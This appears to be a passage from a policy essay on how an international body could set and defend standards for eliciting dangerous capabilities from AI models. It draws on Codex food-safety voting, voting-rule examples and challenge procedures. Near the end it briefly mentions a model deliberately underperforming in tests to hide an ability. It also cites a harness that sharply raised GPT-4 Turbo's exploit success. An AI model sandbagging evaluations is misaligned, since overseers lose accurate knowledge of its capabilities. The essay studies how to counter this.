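The US and China agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they added a channel for warning each other about incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence" and that China's foreign ministry said it respected that wording.

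The most promising news for elicitation came on 10 November, when US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) gives the same account of the speech and adds his warning against illusions about the two countries' differences.

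Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed, by Bessent's account, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that Trump also called minimal safeguards positive but said he and Xi had not discussed what they would be. The same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for wider cooperation and promotes open-source AI, which also helps Chinese developers find users abroad.

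Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected an incident notification system but no comprehensive governance. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow. Britain wants a wider AI pact by the G20 summit of November 2027, but the pact would need American and Chinese approval, according to a Politico report relayed by enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. A binding body looks out of reach for now, so a weaker remedy that both countries might accept is more useful than a stronger one that either would refuse.

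### Seats, chairs and terms

A nationality cap would keep any state from filling the body with its own people. With two seats out of fifteen, a state would be six votes short of a majority, although its members could still decide a vote that the others split seven to six. The cap would also reduce the body's expertise, because the United States and Britain could fill only four seats between them, and the other eleven would go to places where few people have tested unreleased models. And because the cap is based on citizenship, a Canadian who had spent her whole career in San Francisco would not count toward the American limit.

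China would probably accept a cap, because British and American experts could dominate the body without one. The United States might not, since it voted against appointing the members of the UN panel, which has a cap of two.

Regional seats would do more harm to the quality of the tests. If each of the UN's five regional groups had three of the fifteen seats, American and British experts would have to share three with the rest of western Europe, Canada and Australia. China would compete for another three with Japan, India, South Korea and Singapore. Beijing would probably still support the idea because it appeals to developing countries, and Washington would probably oppose it for the same reason. Reserving places for trainees and advisers by region would do less harm.

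A chair decides what the members discuss and when to end a discussion. Rotating the post each year would stop one state from keeping it, but a new chair needs months to learn the job, and models change a lot in that time. The two leading states might agree to rotation if each got a turn, but then resent the other's year as chair. The body could instead let any five members put an item on the agenda, no matter who was chair, which would take almost no extra work.

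Good evidence supports limiting members to a single term. Erik Voeten (2008), in *The Impartiality of International Judges*, studied dissents at the European Court of Human Rights and found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to favour their own governments. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean judge on the World Trade Organization's appeals body, because it objected to decisions he had taken part in. A single term of perhaps six years would remove the threat of being denied a second one, but it would also force out good members.

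The United States then blocked every new appointment to the WTO's appeals body, which could no longer hear cases after December 2019. A treaty should therefore keep members in office until their successors take over. This rule would deny the United States a tactic it has used, so its agreement is doubtful, but China would have little reason to object.

### Money and immunity

Assessed contributions are dues that a treaty requires its members to pay, usually according to the size of their economies. They prevent a state from offering money for one project that suits it, but not from withholding its share. The OPCW already had assessed contributions when the United States forced Bustani out. UNESCO lost more than a fifth of its budget in 2011, when the United States stopped paying after the agency admitted Palestine.

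On the UN's current scale, the United States and China together would pay about 42% of the technical body's costs. A lower ceiling on each state's share would be safer. If no state paid more than 10% of a $100 million budget, losing one contributor would cost at most $10 million, which a reserve could cover for a year or two. Other countries would have to pay more, but the total is small for a group of governments. Both leading states might welcome the lower bill, though the United States would be less pleased to lose the leverage that comes with a large share.

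Immunity would protect members from prosecution and lawsuits over what they said or did for the body. Both countries have joined the UN convention that gives UN experts this protection, so asking them to extend it to a technical body would be a modest request. Immunity would do little to slow the body or make it less competent, but it could protect a member who leaked a company's secrets unless the body could waive it. It also wouldn't stop a government from ending a member's grant or refusing her a promotion. Governments could penalize foreign members too. In 2025 the United States put sanctions on several judges of the International Criminal Court, which cut them off from American banks and services.

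### Rival institutes testing the same model

In parallel testing, two institutes from rival states would test the same model separately and compare their results. The OPCW similarly sends chemical samples to, normally, at least two approved laboratories. In 1988, American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear explosion in Kazakhstan and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada, to settle a dispute over how well each side could judge the size of the other's tests.

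The method suits elicitation because the other side can check a success. If a Chinese institute says an American model broke into a simulated power grid, it can hand over the full record, and American testers can run the same steps. A failure proves much less, so the body could count the highest score the other side reproduced. A rival's wish to embarrass the developer would then help prevent under-elicitation.

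This rule would also make secret methods less useful to a rival, because a result that the other side couldn't reproduce would not count. The standard would still need a fixed token budget, so that neither institute could use unlimited tokens on the other country's models, and unseen tasks, so that neither could tune its prompts to the answers. Computing would cost little, but two sets of skilled testers would cost more, and disagreements would add weeks. CAISSI would need a larger budget and a permanent director.

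Full parallel testing of closed American models looks politically impossible at present. The American government hesitated over British testers, so it is very unlikely to give Chinese testers a version of Mythos without safeguards, which could teach them how to attack American networks. Bessent has said that American developers must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Beijing would presumably be just as protective of its strongest unreleased systems.

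An exchange of testing practices could start with an open-weight model, which avoids the problem of access. For closed models, a rival state could supply sealed tasks and scoring software, and the home state's institute could run them while testers from a third country watched. The rival would learn the score without getting access to the model. But it couldn't adapt its prompts to the model's responses, so the test would miss some of the ability a determined attacker would find.

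## How to divide powers among experts, states and companies

The three groups have claims to different parts of the work. Experts can judge what a model can do, governments can accept a duty on behalf of a country, and developers know their own models best. They compete for the same fifteen seats only if one committee does all of the work.

Producing an elicitation standard involves at least five tasks. Most parts of this arrangement exist in other fields, though no treaty divides the tasks exactly like this.

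| Task | Who should lead | What the others can do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying methods | anyone, especially developers | suggest improvements |
| Drafting the standard | experts in a personal capacity | give evidence when the drafters ask |
| Testing the draft | government institutes and independent evaluators | developers provide access |
| Adopting it | state delegates | experts point out changes that contradict the test results |
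| Hearing challenges | a small panel that had no part in the draft | anyone with access to a model can bring a challenge |

Companies can safely supply methods because testers can check a method by running it. If a developer's engineer suggests a harness that raises a model's score, her motives hardly matter. Her claim that no better harness exists would deserve much less trust, because testers can't confirm it by running the harness.

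Thurnherr and colleagues use similar reasoning to decide who should develop tests. They first ask who is capable of building a test, which depends on skills, money, security clearances and access to the model. Then they ask who is suitable, which depends on speed, independence and whether a public body could detect a bad test. For cyber tests that use only a model's ordinary interface, they would have governments fund several outside groups, and perhaps also make companies develop tests that others can verify. Speed becomes more important if a danger is close and no adequate test exists. A technical body could then accept a company's method for a few months while its experts worked on a better one.

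Testing the draft is the easiest step to forget. The testers could apply it to an older open-weight model that outsiders have spent a year or two trying to improve, then compare the score with the best published one. If it is much lower, the draft is too lax. The drafters shouldn't run this check alone, since they will want their own work to pass. Passing would also be only limited evidence that the draft works on new models, because testers can't rely on well-known techniques for them as they can for an old model.

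### How food safety divides the work

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, where governments set international food standards, has long divided powers between experts and states. Experts on the Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization, assess risks and propose maximum residue limits. The governments in the commission decide whether to adopt those limits. According to FAO, JECFA has met since 1956 and has evaluated more than 2,600 food additives and residues of about 75 veterinary drugs.

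Experts on the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) serve in a personal capacity for up to five years, according to Codex Alimentarius. Each meeting draws different people from a roster, depending on the subject. Food Safety Magazine's *FAO Announces JECFA Roster for 2023–2027* reports that the current roster has 133 experts from 34 countries. A roster could help an elicitation body manage conflicts of interest, because the organisers could leave an expert with a conflict out of one meeting and invite her to the next. A fixed committee of fifteen would have to rely on recusal. But AI has far fewer experts to fill a roster.

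The states usually accept what the experts propose. At its 2012 session, the commission adopted more than 270 limits on pesticide residues, and the serious dispute was over a drug for pigs and cattle.

### The ractopamine vote

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes animals leaner. The United States, Brazil and Canada wanted an international residue limit, which would help their meat exports, while the European Union, China and Taiwan allowed no residue. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements, a national food rule based on a Codex standard is presumed to comply with trade law. Once a limit existed, exporters could more easily challenge a country that banned the meat.

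JECFA evaluated the drug several times and proposed limits, but the commission normally decides by consensus and could not reach one. An informal group of eleven members, including the United States, the EU and China, met several times before the 2011 session to look for a compromise, according to an extract from the official report published by the University of Reading (2011), but did not find one. American officials then complained in a statement from USTR, the US trade office, that political considerations should not cloud the commission's decisions.

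In July 2012 Ghana asked for a vote and the EU asked for a secret ballot. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) shows that members approved the secret ballot by 92 votes to 41, holding a vote on adoption by 68 to 64, and the limits by 69 to 67. The final vote would have been tied if one supporter had voted against the limits. Seven members abstained from it, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*.

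The two sides described the dispute differently. The American delegation reported that JECFA had resolved the scientific issues, apart from a limit for lung tissue, and that opponents were mostly worried about consumers' concerns. Draft conclusions in the Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012) mention ethical concerns about animals but also cite "persisting scientific uncertainty", based on a 2009 opinion from the EU's own food safety agency. Matsuo, Minato and Shiroyama (2015) find that the scientific debate was real but that factors other than science were the underlying cause of the controversy. Separating assessment from decision evidently didn't stop states from disputing the science when they had their own experts to cite.

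The narrow result also weakened the standard. Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012) reports that the EU's agriculture ministers that October deplored its adoption, and that the draft conclusions supported keeping the EU's ban. *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance* (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012) asks whether a standard adopted by such a margin could realistically carry the same weight as one adopted by consensus. Even the American delegation, which was on the winning side, said that voting should be a rare exception.

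One idea in the European draft was to require a large majority whenever a vote was unavoidable. Another was to suspend work on a standard at the last step until members reached consensus. Codex's limits for a growth hormone used in dairy cows had already been stuck at the last step since 1995, and in 2012 members sent the hormone back for another scientific review. A seventeen-year delay is tolerable when the science changes slowly, but an elicitation standard would be out of date after a year.

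### What Codex did differently in 2023

Another growth promoter, zilpaterol, caused a similar dispute. In 2012 the EU and others opposed even asking JECFA to assess it, arguing that the EU would block consensus and the assessment would waste time and money. The commission put the drug on JECFA's list anyway, after FAO's lawyer pointed out that the commission had always listed substances that met the criteria.

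By 2023 JECFA had recommended limits. According to USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 46th Session* (2023), the chair asked members to reconfirm that JECFA's assessment was a sound basis for the limits, and they did so before discussing their other objections. Britain suggested a footnote that would let countries decline to accept the limits, but the United States and many others thought it would devalue the standard. The members adopted the limits by 88 votes to 49. The report comes from a delegation that wanted this outcome, but the vote was clearly less close than the one on ractopamine.

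A technical body could copy this order, with delegates voting first on whether the test results were sound and then on how much testing to require. A government that wanted to protect a national company would find it harder to present commercial concerns as doubts about the data. The body should also prevent delegates from blocking an assessment because they expect to dislike its findings.

Countries that lose a vote have more freedom under Codex than they would under a treaty on dangerous AI. Codex standards are voluntary, so a losing country can record a reservation and keep its own law, though it may then have to defend that law in a trade dispute. An AI treaty could let a country test more than the standard requires, but not less, because developers would otherwise want to move to the country with the weakest tests. A country that lost by even two votes would have to comply, break the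 treaty or leave it.

### Proposals for AI bodies

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the think tanks RAND and Interface, proposed a European body for general-purpose AI (GPAI) that would come close to an elicitation committee. Its members would include academics, auditors, people from civil society, regulators, and government experts serving in a personal capacity. Company employees could join if the taskforce sat within the EU's Advisory Forum, but not if it sat within the scientific panel. Companies could give evidence in either case.

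The taskforce would publish updated standards perhaps every twelve months, or sooner after a qualified alert. It would also approve outside evaluators and audit tests run by those evaluators, developers and the European AI Office. These jobs are better kept separate, because if the taskforce wrote a standard that missed an important method, its auditors would have to criticise their own colleagues to report the gap. Paskov and colleagues worry more about slow procedures, uncompetitive salaries and a false sense of security. They also warn that strict conflict-of-interest rules and a need for consensus could slow the taskforce down.

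Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, separated the groups more fully. Their design, for a panel that would write reports rather than binding standards, had these layers:

- A council of 40 states, elected by the UN General Assembly, would approve the experts and the annual report.
- A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write that report. People with current direct ties to industry or government could not apply, but former employees could.
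- Four working groups of 15 to 20 specialists would supply the material. Each could include up to three people with outside ties, such as to industry.
- Separate advisory councils for industry and civil society would comment on drafts.

The UN chose a simpler panel with no council of states. The proposal is still useful for its voting rules, which protect the experts' text but leave room for political influence. The experts' wording would be the default, and the council of states could change it only with a two-thirds majority. Any state could add a dissenting footnote, and so could the industry council if its members were unanimous.

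But the council would also have to approve the finished report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds. Fourteen of the 40 states could therefore block the whole document, even though they could not rewrite a sentence of it. Blocking a report might cause little more than embarrassment, since the working groups would already have published their drafts, but if states blocked an elicitation standard, testers would have no rule or would go on using an old one. To make the experts' draft a true default, a treaty would have to bring it into force on a fixed date unless two-thirds of the states voted to change it.

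### What the voting rule changes

A hypothetical example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose fifteen members must set a test budget per task. One favours $1,000, the next $2,000, and so on up to $15,000. Each accepts any budget up to their own figure and opposes anything higher. Now suppose someone replaces the three strictest members, who favour $13,000 to $15,000, with captured members who favour a budget of zero.

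| Voting rule | Largest budget the body adopts | With three captured members |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | $1,000 | $0 |
| Two-thirds must approve | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| Simple majority must approve | $8,000 | $5,000 |
| Draft stands unless two-thirds object | $10,000 | $7,000 |

Two-thirds of fifteen members is ten. A budget of $6,000 gets ten votes, from the members whose figures run from $6,000 to $15,000, while $7,000 gets only nine. If the draft stands unless ten members object, a draft budget of $10,000 stands because only nine object.

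The three captured seats cut the budget by at most $3,000. Moving from unanimity to a rule where a draft stands unless two-thirds object raises the budget by $9,000, or by $7,000 if the body already has the captured members. Under that rule, a body with captured members would require more testing than one without captured members that needed two-thirds to approve. Smaller rule changes have less effect. Going from a two-thirds vote to a simple majority adds only $2,000, which is less than the three captured seats would remove.

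The biggest omission is the drafter's role. The table assumes that the drafter proposes the largest budget that can pass, and that no member minds a budget being too small. Suppose instead that each of the original fifteen members prefers the budget closest to their own figure, and that changing the draft takes ten votes. Any draft from $6,000 to $10,000 would then stand unamended, so a drafter could choose $6,000 to get a lax standard or $10,000 to get a strict one. Protecting the draft from delegates therefore makes it more valuable to capture the drafters. If a simple majority could amend the draft, the budget would end up at $8,000 whoever wrote it.

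The example also leaves out persuasion, deals between members and false statements about what they would accept. It doesn't show whether $10,000 is a better budget than $6,000, since a large sum spent on a poor harness may reveal very little. It also assumes that no member leaves. Unanimity gives the weakest standard but no member a reason to leave, whereas a state that regularly lost votes on its own companies' models might quit the treaty.

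### Challenging a lax standard

Whatever the rule, the body may adopt a standard that misses much of what models can do. Nobody can prove that a standard uses the strongest possible elicitation method, but an outsider with a stronger one could expose the gap by running it.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from 2024, though the point doesn't depend on the model. In a benchmark test, GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of programming flaw. When researchers built a new harness around the same model, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. If a treaty had set a limit of 50%, the original test would have cleared a model that went well over the limit with the new harness.

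A challenge procedure could turn such a discovery into a correction:

1. The challenger submits the method in confidence, with its results and its cost.
2. An institute that had no part in the draft runs both the standard test and the new method on the same model, using tasks the challenger hasn't seen.
3. The challenge succeeds if the new method wins by a margin fixed in advance and costs no more than the attacker named in the treaty could spend.
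4. The method becomes part of the required test, and the technical body has perhaps sixty days to replace it with something better.

The margin is necessary because scores vary by chance. On 100 tasks, an increase from 20 successes to 26 could easily be luck. The unseen tasks guard against a method that merely happens to suit the old ones.

This procedure would work much the same whether experts, delegates or company engineers had written the standard. It would also catch errors that companies have no reason to report, because rival developers and states would have a motive to look for them, as would independent researchers if the body paid a reward.

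A challenge can't settle every dispute, though. Showing that a model scores higher with $8,000 per task than with $5,000 refutes a claim that the scores had levelled off. It doesn't show that the treaty should require $8,000, because that depends on which attackers the states want to guard against. A company could also challenge a standard as too strict, for instance by showing that a high score came from leaked answers, but it would have more trouble proving that no real attacker would use a particular method.

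### Where challenges would fall short

The first obstacle is access. Without a right to test closed models, the only possible challengers would be people the developer had already let in. An outsider could demonstrate a method on an open-weight model, but it might not work on a closed one. Paskov and colleagues list kinds of access that would do much to solve this, including versions of the model without safeguards, permission to train the model further and a description of its training data. They suggest secure rooms on the developer's premises for the most sensitive work. They also want test software that works with any model, which would make it easier for an institute to repeat a challenger's run.

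Intelligence services and developers would have little reason to reveal their methods, so the procedure would miss some of the best ones. A challenger who did reveal a method might give attackers a useful tool. The panel could hear such cases in private and publish only the scores and the general type of method. Outsiders would then have to trust the institute that ran the test, so a second institute in another country should repeat it.

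Only companies and governments might be able to afford a challenge. At $10,000 per task, a test of 100 tasks costs $1 million, and the institute has to run two. A preliminary round with ten tasks would cost a tenth as much and would screen out most weak challenges. The body could refund successful challengers and pay them a reward, as software companies pay people who find security flaws. It would also need to stop a rich developer from filing repeated challenges to keep the testers busy.

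Challenges are harder to handle when their results could be hazardous. A successful challenge to a cyber test can end with a break-in to a simulated network, but a successful challenge to a biological test might produce usable instructions for a weapon. The body could allow only cleared staff at government institutes to attempt biological challenges, but then the tests for some of the worst dangers would have the fewest challengers.

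A standard that nobody has challenged may still be lax, for any of these reasons. The procedure would also be less effective against models that act on their own, because a model that deliberately did badly in tests might hide the same ability from every challenger.

### Reasons and minority opinions

Challenges would be easier if the technical body published its reasons. These should include the scores at every budget the testers tried and the methods they rejected. If delegates cut the experts' proposed budget from $10,000 to $6,000, they should have to explain why. The body would have to withhold the most hazardous details, but the public could still see whether the delegates had accepted a small or large loss of accuracy.

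Drafters who disagree should be able to publish a minority opinion. FAO's principles for scientific advice call for due respect and consideration for minority scientific opinion, and the ozone treaty's committees must report such views. On an elicitation body, a minority opinion could also give challengers something to test. If two of the fifteen experts think a week of further training would double a model's score, anyone with access can try it.

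A secret ballot protects a delegate's country from a powerful country that might punish it, but it also hides her vote from the public at home. The EU asked for secrecy in the ractopamine vote, and some of its governments then wanted future votes to be transparent. States should probably vote openly on an elicitation standard, because they are making a political choice that their citizens can hold them responsible for. Experts from countries that punish dissent have a stronger case for a secret ballot, and they could publish their reasons without their names.
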